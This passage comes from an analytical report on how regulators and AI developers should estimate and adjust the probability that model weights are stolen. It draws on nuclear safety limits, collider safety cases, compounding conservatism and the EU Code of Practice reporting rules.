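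A model is sound if it is accurate enough for the decision. It can still be sound if the true value of a step lies within the analyst's stated range, but leaving out a route to theft that doubles the risk makes it unsound. The figures here assume that the analyst has already added the known missing routes, such as bribery and forgotten copies, and that the mean risk with them included is 2.7%.

The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test shows that a model can fail even when the theory behind it is sound. The designers at Los Alamos understood the physics, but their model ignored how one ingredient, lithium-7, would react. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

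### How often arguments are flawed

To estimate the chance that an argument is unsound, Ord and colleagues start with retracted scientific papers. In a large database of biomedical research, the raw retraction rate was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but 62% of those between 1982 and 2002 were for honest errors. The true rate of serious flaws is probably higher than the retraction rate, because some errors go unnoticed and others are not bad enough for a retraction.

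Simple calculation mistakes are also common. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug roughly 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Most of these errors would not have changed a conclusion, so the 11% does not measure how often arguments are unsound.

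If a theft model were as reliable as a published paper, with a 1% chance of being unsound, the running example's total would be 2.9%, and the developer would pass. Theft models are new and untested, so they are unlikely to be that reliable. But the retraction data give no particular reason to choose 10%.

### The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Two physicists, Giddings and Mangano, concluded in a safety paper that there was no significant risk. Ord and colleagues asked how reliable that conclusion had to be.

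Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments that seemed this good had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it overconfident to assign such a low probability without a substantial argument, which nobody had offered. They concluded that the safety report should not be the final word and that the physicists needed help from other disciplines, though they did not conclude that the collider was dangerous.

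The safety case for an earlier collider, on Long Island in New York, shows that one flaw in 10,000 was a generous assumption. It put the risk of a particular disaster below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being wrong, more than a million times the limit it was meant to establish. The argument did have a flaw. It relied on the Earth and stars having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original, so an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion.

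The case for the Geneva collider changed more than once. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, gives the sequence:

- In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole.
- In 2001, two teams showed that this one might.
- In 2003, a report by CERN, the laboratory that runs it, said that any black holes would evaporate at once.
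- In 2004, a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned it.
- In 2008, Giddings and Mangano based their case largely on observations of stars.

Each time, the researchers gave new reasons for the same conclusion. Johnson thinks this could mean they were working towards a result they wanted, though he adds that it does not make the collider dangerous. A regulator could watch for the same pattern in theft models. If a developer's argument for a 2.7% risk fails and the developer soon offers a different argument for the same figure, the regulator has reason to raise its estimate of the chance that the model is unsound.

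Ord and colleagues consider their method most useful for tiny probabilities, because an error term of one in 100,000 hardly matters when the modelled risk is already 10%. The modelled theft risk of 2.7% is not tiny, but the correction still matters because the error term is 3 percentage points (10% × 30%), which is larger than the modelled risk.

### The most cautious version

An analyst may be unwilling to guess the theft risk in the unsound case. The cautious choice is then to set it to 1, as if theft were certain whenever the argument fails. Let y be the claimed upper limit on the risk and x the analyst's doubt, meaning the chance that the true risk is above y. In the worst case, the risk is exactly y if the claim is true and 1 if it is false, so

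P(theft) ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) derived this bound in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* to test the common informal argument that confidence in a very low failure rate makes it safe to treat a higher rate as certain. The bound shows that an engineer who is 99% confident that software fails less than once in 100,000 uses can't safely treat a rate of one in 1,000 as certain, because the 1% doubt alone allows a failure rate of one in 100.

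If the developer's analyst is 90% confident that the theft risk is at most 1%, the guarantee is only

0.1 + 0.01 − 0.001 = 10.9%

To guarantee a risk of at most 5% with the same 1% limit, the analyst would need to be about 96% confident in that limit. Lowering the limit barely helps. Even a limit of zero, meaning theft is impossible, would require 95% confidence, because the guaranteed figure can't be lower than the chance that the limit is wrong.

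The bound uses little of what the analyst knows. In the running example's lognormal distribution, the analyst is 95% confident that the risk is at most 10%, which gives a bound of 14.5%. Choosing a different percentile would not bring the bound below 14%, although the distribution's mean is 2.7%. Bishop and colleagues themselves call the bound too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone.

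The upper bound on the chance of failure becomes much lower after a few successful tests. In one example, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands. The bound is about 1 in 95 before any testing and about 1 in 1,750 after 50 demands without a failure.

The same calculation for theft, starting from 90% confidence in a 1% limit, gives:

| Clean attack exercises | Guaranteed theft risk for one campaign |
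|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 1.4% |

One failed attack has such a large effect because it shows that theft is not certain. The worst case is then a risk of roughly 52% if the model is wrong, which was given a 10% chance before the exercise.

This result differs from the earlier one, that a developer needs 59 clean exercises to show that the risk is below 5%, because the earlier method used only the test results. This method starts with an analyst who was already 90% confident that the risk was at most 1%, and its result depends mostly on that confidence. The exercises also count only if they could expose the flaw in the model. If the model is unsound because an employee would take a bribe, and the testers are not allowed to offer one, a clean exercise should not lower the guaranteed upper bound at all.

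The guaranteed upper bound stays above the original 1% limit however many tests the system passes. Bishop and colleagues show that the bound can fall further if the expert also assigns some probability to the system having no faults. That can be reasonable for a short, simple program, but few people would do it for a company's entire defence against theft.

### An added term sets a floor

With a 10% chance of unsoundness and a 30% risk in that case, the added term is 3 percentage points whatever the model's result. A multiplier, in contrast, shrinks along with the modelled risk:

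| Modelled mean | Multiplied by 5 | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 13% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 5% | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 3.0% |

The factor of 5 is stricter when the modelled mean is above about 0.7%, and the added term is stricter below that. To pass with the added term, the developer in the running example only needs to cut its modelled mean from 2.7% to 2.2%. But if the tolerance were 1%, no modelled mean would be low enough. The developer would have to make the argument more reliable, or make theft less likely if the argument is wrong.

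In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) use the formula but replace certain failure with a credible worst case. Suppose an analysis puts a new system's chance of catastrophic failure at one in a billion per use. The assessor is 99% confident in this figure and thinks the true one could not be above one in 1,000. The upper bound is then about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the claimed risk. Showing that the risk is below one in a billion, with the same 99% confidence, would make no practical difference to this bound.

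The choice between a multiplier and an added term depends on what the decision-maker is worried about. A multiplier suits omitted risks that fall when security improves in general, while an added term suits mistakes that such improvements wouldn't fix, such as an unrecorded copy of the weights. A regulator who uses both for the same omission counts it twice.

### Limits on what UK nuclear operators may claim

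The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety in Britain, has long limited how low a failure probability operators may claim. ONR bases these limits on engineering judgement rather than on the formula, but they have a similar effect.

ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, treats one failure in 10,000 demands as the best reliability that can be justified for any single computer-based safety system. An operator who calculates one in a million can still claim only one in 10,000, although ONR may accept a better figure if software engineering advances. Supporting one in 10,000 with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, by the same formula as for clean attack exercises, and supporting one in 100,000 would take ten times as many.

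The guide also sets stricter limits where there is less evidence:

- Unless the operator provides a robust justification, inspectors should assume that a computer-based system could fail on about 3 demands in 10.
- When several minor computer-based systems each reduce the risk from the same fault, the operator should claim no more than about a tenfold reduction for all of them together.

Without a cap, a developer modelling theft could list ten weak controls that each stop half of all attackers, multiply their failure rates, and claim that only about one attacker in 1,000 gets through. Under a tenfold cap like ONR's, it could claim no better than one in 10.

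A separate limit covers common-cause failure. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands, multiplying gives one joint failure in a million, and a third pump would make it one in a billion. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014 edition, revised 2020) says that claims for common-cause failure should generally be no better than one in 100,000 demands for a simple system. For a complex or novel one, the limit may have to be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. ONR would consider a better claim in exceptional circumstances if the operator had a strong case.

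ONR is now replacing these principles. In the 2026 draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the principle on common-cause failure no longer gives a number. The draft still says that the possibility of such a failure limits overall reliability, however many duplicate systems there are. The change may be only editorial, since ONR's *Consultation Document* (2026) says the new edition is much shorter and leaves detail to supporting guidance. ONR planned to publish the final version by the end of 2026.

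An operator who reaches a limit has to add a different kind of protection. The designers of the Sizewell B reactor originally wanted its software-based protection system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. As Bishop and colleagues recount, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler system that used no software could support a stronger claim. Later tests of the software supported the one in 1,000 figure with high confidence. Multiplying the figures for the two systems allowed a combined claim of one in 10 million. ONR says it is still an open question whether an operator could do this if both systems were complex and computer-based, since they might fail on the same demands.

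An AI developer that could not get its risk estimate below a regulator's floor by analysis could similarly add a control that works even if the theft model is wrong, such as a physical limit on how much data can leave the building in a day.

### Choosing the two numbers

The 10% and the 30% in the formula are guesses, so a decision-maker who distrusts the model's 2.7% has little reason to trust an answer that depends mainly on these two less well supported numbers. Ord and colleagues accept that both are very hard to estimate, but argue that even crude values can change how we see a risk.

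Leaving the terms out is also a guess, because it sets the chance of unsoundness to zero. It is better to try a range of values and see where the verdict changes:

| Chance that the model is unsound | Total if the risk is then 10% | Total if it is 30% | Total if theft is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 5.4% | 12.4% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 8.1% | 22.1% |

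If an unsound model would mean a 10% risk of theft, the developer passes unless the chance of unsoundness is above 32%. If an unsound model would mean certain theft, the limit is 2.4%. The developer and regulator can therefore disagree about the chance of unsoundness and still reach the same verdict, as long as they roughly agree on how high the risk would be if the model were unsound.

If the model is wrong, it is still rarely credible to assume that theft is certain. A crime syndicate that tries once a year can fail because of bad luck or incompetence, even against a developer whose analysis is worthless. A more reasonable probability is the one the decision-maker would have chosen without the model, for example from experts' direct estimates for similar companies, raised somewhat because the developer has evidently missed something.

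Bishop and colleagues suggest a series of fallback claims, each of which applies if the one before it is false. Suppose the developer says that if its model is wrong, there is an 80% chance that basic controls hold the risk to 10%, and that theft is certain if they don't. The risk if the model is wrong is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100%, or 28%, and the total risk is 5.2%. If better evidence raised the 80% to 95%, the total would fall to 3.8%, and the developer would pass without changing its main model.

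As Ord and colleagues acknowledge, a model can also be wrong by overstating the risk, though a very low estimate can only be slightly too high. The 12% estimate, which puts all four steps at the top of their ranges, could be too high by more. If an analyst started from 12% and thought the risk in the unsound case was 10%, the formula would lower the total slightly.

### Making an unsound model less likely

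The best way to reduce the added term is to commission a second model. Suppose an independent team also arrives at 2.7%, and each model has a 10% chance of being unsound. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1%, and the total falls to 2.9%. A second model that is only partly independent still helps. If it would be unsound in half the cases where the first is, the chance that both are unsound is 5%, and the total is 4.0%.

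Varying the first model's structure is a weaker check, because the same analyst chooses the variations. Two separate teams can also make the same mistakes, particularly if both take their attack routes from RAND's catalogue. Johnson notes that all five members of the collider's safety group came from CERN's own theory division, and he doubts that anyone could have found particle physicists with no connection to the experiment. AI developers have less excuse for relying on insiders, since many people who understand computer intrusions work for neither a developer nor its suppliers.

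The models can use different methods. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for giving three arguments, each of which would still support the conclusion if the earlier ones failed. They also recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that a separate team act as devil's advocates.

Another check is whether the model correctly predicts events that are smaller and more common than theft. For example, the four-step model predicts that half of all campaigns gain a foothold on the network. Suppose the developer runs a test that a sound model would pass 95% of the time and an unsound one half the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is unsound falls from 10% to 5.5%, and the total risk falls from 5.4% to 4.2%, which is within the tolerance. If it fails, the chance that it is unsound rises to 53% and the total risk to 17%.

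The result depends on how many unsound models the test would detect. A model that describes the network correctly but omits a partner's copy of the weights would still predict the number of footholds accurately. If most plausible flaws are of that type, passing the test should hardly change the 10%, and the money would be better spent on an inventory of every copy.

Data on past models would be the most direct evidence of how often models are wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, describes expensive analyses of very unlikely accidents as "so often wrong", and Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have failed and by how much. A regulator of AI developers could begin by keeping every theft model it receives and recording each later correction that would have changed the verdict. If it recorded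 four such corrections across 40 models, it would have a reason to put the chance that a model is wrong at 10%.

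## How much conservatism to apply, and how to decide

A decision-maker who distrusts a theft estimate can raise the inputs, take an upper percentile, multiply by a safety factor, add a term for the chance that the model is unsound, or lower the tolerance. Each is defensible on its own, but a regulator who did all five would refuse almost every developer, including many whose true risk is well below 5%.

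### How caution adds up

In the running example, the whole route has an error factor of 10. If the four steps are equally uncertain lognormal quantities with independent errors, each has an error factor of about 3.2. An analyst who wants to be 95% sure of not understating the risk may put every step at its own 95th percentile, which is 1.645 standard deviations above its median on a logarithmic scale. The four cautious choices add up in full, but four independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only twice that of one step. The result is therefore

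4 × 1.645 / 2 = 3.29 standard deviations

above the median of the total, which is about the 99.95th percentile. The analyst meant to accept a 1 in 20 chance of understating the risk and ended up with 1 in 2,000. With nine inputs, it would be about 1 in 2.5 million.

The product of the four cautious values is 100 times the median, which would make theft certain. Two of the values are impossible as probabilities, because 0.5 × 3.2 is more than 1. Capping those two at 1 gives a theft probability of 40%, still four times the route's 95th percentile. To get the 95th percentile of the product, the analyst should set each step at about its 79th percentile.

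Jamali (2015), in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, makes the same point with lognormal inputs and adds that caution often builds up faster than expert analysts expect. The Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases*, a guide for the British nuclear industry, warns that analysts can unknowingly reach wildly unrealistic results this way. It recommends applying caution to the analysis as a whole rather than to each element.

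The excess depends on the errors being independent. If all four errors always rise and fall together, the product of the four 95th percentiles is the 95th percentile of the product. Stacking therefore adds less excess when the same few people estimated every step, since their errors are likely to be correlated, though the analyst can instead model the shared error directly.

The rules of Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, are a well-known case of stacking cautious assumptions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had decided how much cancer risk could remain after a clean-up, and that no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed should face a higher risk. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argue that analysts following the EPA's own guidance would combine so many cautious assumptions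 that clean-ups would protect people far more than those two decisions required. Their criticism is that the EPA's methods did not match its goals, so one can accept it without thinking the goals were too strict.

### How uneven caution distorts choices

Conservative estimates can rank risks in the wrong order unless they overstate every risk by the same factor. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) argue in *The Perils of Prudence* that they rarely do. They calculate that doubling each of five independent factors makes the result 32 times too high, while a risk with only two such factors would be 4 times too high. In their main example, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but analysts overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who bans B may push people towards the more dangerous substance.

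The same could happen to a developer choosing where to keep its weights. Suppose the old data centre has a 4% yearly theft risk, which the staff know fairly well. New hardware has an estimated risk of 2%, but a reviewer triples the figure because the hardware is unfamiliar. The developer then compares 4% with 6% and leaves the weights where they are. If the factor of 3 is a fair correction for flaws that nobody has found yet, 6% is the best estimate and the developer is right to stay. If it is only caution, the developer has kept a risk twice as high as the new hardware's.

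Nichols and Zeckhauser describe a case in which this could have affected a decision. In 1985, the EPA tightened the limit on lead in petrol, a change that it thought might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease. Critics objected that refiners might replace the lead with benzene, which causes cancer. The benzene estimate was extrapolated from workers who had breathed more than 1,000 times the usual concentration, while the lead estimate included only harms documented near current levels. Comparing the two directly could have blocked the lead rule, but it didn't, partly because even the inflated benzene estimate was small, at under four cancers a year from service stations.

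Inflated estimates can also lose their effect. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that policymakers who learn that analysts always exaggerate may start discounting what they hear. A board that receives a theft estimate of 12% and treats it as 2% gains nothing from the caution, and it will apply the same discount when an estimate of 12% is not inflated.

Aven (2016), in *On the use of conservatism in risk assessments*, concludes that analysts should use their best judgements inside the assessment rather than conservative ones, so that people can compare options. They should then test how sensitive the result is and state how strong the knowledge behind it is. Aven grants that cautious inputs have a practical use. If a developer would pass even with every step at the top of its range, there is strong support for passing it without a finer analysis. Failing this test, as the running example does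 at 12%, shows only that a better analysis is necessary, so it is a poor basis for refusing a developer.

### The case for cautious estimates

The fullest defence of deliberate caution comes from Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to an American scientific review of how the EPA assesses risk. Finkel separates two complaints about overly conservative estimates. Some critics object that the assessor is more cautious than they would like, which is a disagreement about values, while others object that the estimate is more cautious than the assessor intended, which is an error in the assessment. He defends only deliberate caution, so his argument does not excuse an analyst who aims for the 95th percentile and produces the 99.95th. He also saw little evidence that the EPA's figures were much higher than a 95th or 99th percentile.

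Finkel mainly argues that one of the two possible errors is worse than the other. Someone catching a plane would much rather arrive ten minutes early than ten minutes late, so she plans for a long queue even if there may be none. A reply in the same review, the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, uses the same example to argue that the traveller is better off hearing that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20% chance of a delay of 10 to 30 minutes, and then deciding for herself when to leave. For weight theft, the reply is more convincing. The 5% tolerance can already reflect how much worse a theft is than a refusal, so an analyst who also inflates the estimate makes part of the decision without telling anyone.

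His mathematical argument is that caution may do no more than raise an estimate to the mean. If an uncertain quantity has a standard deviation of a factor of 10, its mean is 14 times its median, close to the 90th percentile at 19 times. Figures that look extreme may therefore be close to the best single number, however many of them the analyst multiplies. The argument holds for some cancer estimates, but not for the steps of an attack. The mean of a lognormal quantity reaches its 95th percentile only if the error factor is about 220, and because a probability can't exceed 1, a step with a median of 0.2 can't be more than five times too low. In the running example, the mean of each step is at about its 64th percentile.

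Finkel's third point is about omissions. His earlier article, *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, notes that cancer assessments commonly ignored the chemicals people inhale from hot shower water, as well as large differences in how susceptible people are. Cautious assumptions elsewhere may have made up for this. Similarly, a theft model that ignores bribery might still get the total risk about right if it overestimates the chance that the controls around the weights will fail. But that would be luck, and the developer would then spend its money on the wrong defence.

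The same article shows how hard it is to judge caution by eye. The EPA had lowered its estimate of how strongly the solvent methylene chloride causes cancer by a factor of 9. Researchers who worked out the full uncertainty found that, if the agency wanted a 95th-percentile estimate, it might have needed to raise the old figure by a factor of 1.5. Counting the cautious assumptions in a theft model is therefore a poor way to decide whether it is too cautious, and someone has to calculate where the result falls in the distribution.

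The two sides of the review also disagreed about incentives. Finkel thought that more research money went into showing that risks were lower than into showing that they were higher, so regulators should start with high estimates and let the research bring them down. The National Academies reply raised the concern that nobody would pay to produce new evidence if it had to pass a test of caution before it could replace an assumption. It gave the example of formaldehyde, where better data on how much of the chemical reaches the tissue cut the upper estimate of cancer risk at one concentration from 1.6% to 0.033%.

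Finkel's starting point suits the risk of model theft because a developer controls most of the evidence about its own security and has every reason to produce the favourable part. A regulator can assign a high probability of success to any step in the theft that hasn't been tested, and let the developer lower that estimate with tests. To meet the objection about incentives, the regulator should say beforehand which test result would justify a lower estimate.

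### Correcting a bias and adding caution

A safety factor of 5 corrects for bias if the analyst expects the true theft risk to be about five times the modelled one. It is deliberate caution if the analyst expects the true risk to be only twice the modelled one but chooses 5 to be safe.

The difference matters most when someone combines several adjustments. In the running example, a reviewer might take the 95th percentile, 10%, because the model's estimate is uncertain, and then multiply it by 5 because the model is incomplete, which gives 50%, ten times the tolerance.

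This may count the same ignorance twice, and it is likely to do so in any of these cases:

- The staff widened their ranges because they suspected that the model was missing something.
- The reviewer chose the 95th percentile out of general distrust of the model, with no particular level of assurance in mind.
- The factor comes from past ratios of actual to modelled risk, which include known dangers that analysts underrated as well as unknown ones.

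Applying a safety factor to an upper percentile of the modelled risk is justified when the percentile covers only uncertainty about the listed steps, the factor covers only routes outside the model, and the decision requires a stated level of assurance. For example, if the 95th percentile of the modelled risk is 10% and the total risk is five times the modelled risk in every case, the 95th percentile of the total risk is 50%.

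But nobody knows the ratio of total to modelled risk that precisely, and an analyst who is unsure of it shouldn't multiply its upper value by the upper value of the modelled risk. Everett and Dezfuli's illustrative distribution for omitted risk gives the ratio a median of about 3.4 and a 95th percentile of about 6.8. Multiplying that 95th percentile by the 95th percentile of the modelled risk gives 68%. If the ratio is independent of the modelled risk and roughly lognormal, the 95th percentile of the total is only about 38%, because both quantities are unlikely to be so high at once.

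A reviewer can check whether two adjustments overlap by asking what new fact would remove each one. If a full inventory of every copy of the weights would justify both a narrower range and a smaller safety factor, the two adjustments were made for the same reason, and the reviewer should adjust for it only once.

### Margins already in the tolerance

The tolerance may contain some caution too. Suppose a regulator will accept a 1% yearly chance of some serious harm and thinks one theft in ten would cause it. That implies tolerating a 10% yearly chance of theft. To be safe, the regulator assumes that one theft in five would cause the harm and announces a tolerance of 5%, which already includes a safety factor of 2.

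If a reviewer then doubles the running example's mean of 2.7% as a precaution, the developer fails at 5.3%. It would pass easily without the hidden factor in the tolerance. But doubling the mean to correct for omitted routes doesn't repeat the regulator's caution, because the regulator's factor concerns what happens after a theft.

Some laws deliberately build a safety margin into the limit. The American Clean Air Act required limits with "an ample margin of safety", and Finkel cites a 1987 court ruling that let the EPA set a limit below the level it had found safe, to allow for the weaknesses of risk assessment. An analyst using such a limit should check which weaknesses it already covers before raising the risk estimate to allow for any of them.

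### A procedure

The critics and defenders of conservatism agree on more than their titles suggest. Nichols and Zeckhauser want caution in the decision and not in the estimate, and Finkel wants the decision-maker to choose the degree of caution openly. A decision-maker can satisfy both by taking these steps in order:

1. Use best estimates inside the model, with honest ranges, and include every known route. Calculate the mean.
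2. Correct the expected bias once, with the factor or added term that the evidence makes most likely.
3. Add one stated margin for what remains, and set its size by the costs of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting.

In the running example, the mean with bribery included is 3.6%. Applying a factor of 2, the smallest that NASA suggests for a new system, gives 7.3%. The developer fails even without an added margin for caution, and would pass only if the omitted risk were less than about 40% of the modelled risk.

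The third step, adding a margin to the corrected mean, is often unnecessary. A tolerance calculated as the loss from refusing divided by the loss from a theft already reflects the losses from both errors. A margin is reasonable for losses that the tolerance leaves out. Suppose a developer set its tolerance at 5% by counting only its own losses, 5 units from refusing and 100 from a theft. If the public would also lose 100 units from a theft, the tolerance should be 5/200, or 2.5%, so the margin is a factor of 2. If the public would lose 5 units from refusing as well, perhaps because hospitals would wait longer for a useful model, the tolerance is 10/200, which is 5% again, and no margin is needed.

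Sometimes a law fixes the tolerance without reference to costs, and the decision-maker has only to judge whether the developer is over it. Let A be the cost of accepting a developer who is over the tolerance, and R the cost of rejecting one who is within it. If these costs don't depend on how far over or under the developer is, accepting is better when

P(over the tolerance) < R / (A + R)

Doubling the original four-step estimate gives a median risk of 2% and a 26% chance that the risk is over 5%. The decision-maker should accept that risk only if a wrong acceptance is less than about three times as bad as a wrong rejection. Someone who insists on 95% assurance is treating a wrong acceptance as 19 times as bad, and should be willing to say so.

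Decision-makers may not weigh the two errors as the public would. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration puts too much weight on approving a bad drug compared with blocking a good one, partly because it wants to avoid blame. According to the National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, analysts also tend towards caution, because they feel responsible and regard a false assurance of safety as worse than a false alarm. This tendency may be weaker for weight theft, because nobody is blamed for a theft that goes unnoticed. A developer bears most of the loss from a refusal but only part of the loss from a theft, so it is probably biased the other way. Writing down A and R lets each side see what the other has assumed.

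The margin should also shrink as the evidence improves. A percentile rule does this automatically, but a fixed factor of 5 stays the same until someone revises it.

### The running example under each rule

| Rule | Figure compared with 5% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.0% | Pass |
| Mean | 2.7% | Pass |
| Mean, with bribery added | 3.6% | Pass |
| Median × 5 | 5.0% | Pass, exactly at the limit |
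| Range from the 5th to the 95th percentile | 0.1% to 10% | Unresolved |
| Mean × 2 | 5.3% | Fail |
| Mean, with a 10% chance that the model is unsound and the risk is 30% | 5.4% | Fail |
| Mean with bribery added, × 2 | 7.3% | Fail |
| 95th percentile | 10% | Fail |
| Mean × 3.8, the expected multiplier for omitted risk | 10% | Fail |
| 90% confidence in a 1% limit, with theft certain otherwise | 10.9% | Fail |
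| All four steps at the top of the staff's ranges | 12% | Fail |
| Mean × 5 | 13% | Fail |
| All four steps at their own 95th percentiles, capped at 1 | 40% | Fail |
| 95th percentile × 5 | 50% | Fail |

The developer's mean risk passes only if the decision-maker makes no allowance for what the model omits. The developer passes with a large safety factor in only one case, when the factor is applied to the median, which ignores the upper tail. Several of the failures are narrow, and a reasonable person could dispute them by arguing that this developer's model omits unusually little.

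The rules differ much more in what they require the developer to do. To pass the rule that doubles the mean, the developer has to cut its mean from 2.7% to 2.5%. To pass the rule that multiplies the 95th percentile by 5, it has to cut its whole risk tenfold. Most of the harm from excess caution comes from requirements that seem out of reach, because a developer that can't see a way to pass has little reason to make the cheaper improvements.

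### When the result is unresolved

If the decision-maker can't choose between these figures, or the uncertainty interval contains the tolerance, the useful responses are to gather evidence, strengthen the defences, or stop relying on the number.

Evidence is worth gathering only if it could change the decision. Youngblood and Dezfuli note that new information adds little when every reasonable version of the analysis falls on the same side of the limit. When the versions fall on both sides, the analyst can estimate, or at least bound, the information's value.

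Suppose the developer applies no safety factors to the four-step mean of 2.7%, and the main worry is an unrecorded copy of the weights. The staff think there is a 10% chance that one exists and, if it does, a 40% chance each year that someone steals it. Including this risk raises the mean to 6.6%. If a theft means a loss of 100 units and a refusal means a loss of 5, the expected loss from theft is 6.6 units, so the developer should refuse.

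A search of the company's servers would find such a copy 80% of the time, and the developer could then delete it:

| Result of the search | Chance | Mean theft risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a copy, which the developer deletes | 8% | 2.7% |
| Finds nothing | 92% | 3.5% |

The developer can go ahead in both cases, with an average expected loss of 3.4 units. Refusing without a search costs 5 units, so the search is worth up to 1.6 units, or $16 million if a theft would cost $1 billion. Even if the copy were on a partner's server and the developer's only option on finding it were to refuse, the search would be worth about 1.4 units.

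By contrast, a very good result from more attack tests on the controls around the weights might halve the four-step risk, but the total would still be 5.3%, and the developer would still refuse. The tests would have to bring the four-step risk down to about 1% to change that decision. A security team could easily choose them anyway, because they concern the part of the system it understands best.

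The 10% is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. The search is worth at least 0.6 units if the chance of an unrecorded copy is anywhere from 2% to 20%.

The second response is to strengthen the defences and recompute. Halving the success probability of one inner step cuts the four-step mean to 1.3%, or 2.3% with bribery included. Doubling the 2.3% to allow for omitted risk gives 4.6%, and the developer passes. But if the new control doesn't affect routes outside the model, the omitted risk stays at 3.6% and the total is 6.0%.

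Measure 4.2 of the European Commission's Code of Practice has a similar requirement. If a signatory doesn't find the systemic risks acceptable, or can foresee that they will soon stop being acceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it proceeds.

The third response is to require layered defences directly instead of relying on the number. Youngblood and Dezfuli point out that both the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and NASA require important safety systems to tolerate failures, whatever the risk model shows, because engineers can't guarantee a low failure probability for any single component. For model weights, a regulator could require that no single stolen account, bribed employee or software flaw be enough to let an attacker copy them. An inspector can check much of this by following each path to the weights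 and asking what happens when one control fails.

Layers can share a weakness, however, and people can comply with a rule that lists them without improving security. Youngblood and Dezfuli recall that regulators in some industries once assumed prescribed engineering practices would make systems reliable enough, and that this didn't always work. They recommend measuring actual performance where practical. A regulator could therefore require two independent controls on copying, then have testers who start past the first try to get past the second.

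Youngblood and Dezfuli warn that preparing for the worst case, though it may seem simpler than the other approaches, tends either to demand more protection than is sensible or to miss dangers that don't arise in that case. A developer that prepares only for a 1,000-person state operation might spend its budget on defences against exotic hardware attacks and overlook an employee with a grievance.

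### What to record

A later reader should be able to tell which adjustments the decision-maker made, and why. The EU Code gives a good outline. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules, a Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires this to contain:

- a detailed justification for finding the systemic risks acceptable, including the safety margins;
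- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold;
- how the signatory decided to proceed, including any influence from outsiders.

For theft, the first item should list the uncorrected mean, the bias correction and the margin separately, with a reason for each, and give the origin of the tolerance. The second item is easiest to write from a break-even analysis. The developer that passes at 4.6% could list a second campaign a year, a new copy on a partner's server, or testers getting past either inner step more often than the model predicts.

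Under Measure 7.6, signatories update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include one of the listed conditions coming true, a material change in the model or its use, a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, and developments that suggest the assessment is materially inaccurate. Each update includes a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. For their most capable models, signatories also send an update at least every six months.

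Signatories can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed. That exception fits misuse better than theft, because attackers can improve while the model stays the same. The general duty to revise still applies, so a developer would be wise to list a jump in publicly available hacking tools among its conditions for revision. Measure 9.3 sets a separate deadline for theft: a signatory normally has five days to send a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes someone copying out the weights.

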